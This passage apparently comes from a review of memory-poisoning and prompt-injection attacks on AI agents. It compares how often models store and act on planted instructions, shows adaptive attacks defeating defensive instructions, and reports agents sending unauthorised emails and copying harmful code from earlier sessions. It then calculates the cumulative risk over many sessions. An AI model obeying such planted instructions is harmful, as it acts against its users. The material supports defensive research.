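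Defensive instructions had a similar weakness on some models. The best set reduced the share of false preferences that Kimi K2.6 stored from 95% to 6%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 65%. For GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack raised the rate from 1% to 15%. The rate stayed at zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is good evidence that some models can use such instructions well. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian got Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised emails in nearly every scenario after repeated revision, so its resistance in one test may not carry over to another.

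### Small chances over many sessions

Even a model that resists most attacks may give a stored instruction hundreds of chances to work. Take the most resistant model in *Hidden in Memory*, and suppose that all the later requests are unrelated to the poison. Sonnet 4.6's system retrieved a stored action instruction for 14% of such requests, and the model acted on 6% of those it received. The chance of harm in one session, once the poison is in memory, is:

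0.14 × 0.06 = 0.0084, or 0.84%

Assume that sessions are independent, so that each has this same chance whatever happened in the others. Over 250 sessions, about a year of working days, the chance of harm at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.0084)²⁵⁰ ≈ 88%

Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of action instructions, so its run-level reach is about 5.7%, roughly 100 times the end-to-end success rate for a single later session. GPT-5.4 stored 97% of them, and the same calculation gives a reach of 96%.

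In the long run, refusing to store a malicious instruction therefore protects an agent much more than storing it and usually ignoring it, because more sessions can't raise the reach above the write rate. But an attacker can send more documents. If each of 20 documents independently had a 6.5% chance of getting an instruction stored, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 74%.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If instead 0.84% of stored instructions worked in every session and the rest never worked, the share that ever worked would stay at 0.84% however long the user kept the agent. Letta's results in MemoryDojo were close to this pattern.

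Earlier sessions can also make later ones more dangerous. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the secret-key attack on Haiku 4.5, the attack's success rate rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. The first session had often left the harmful code in the project, and the agent then followed it as an example.
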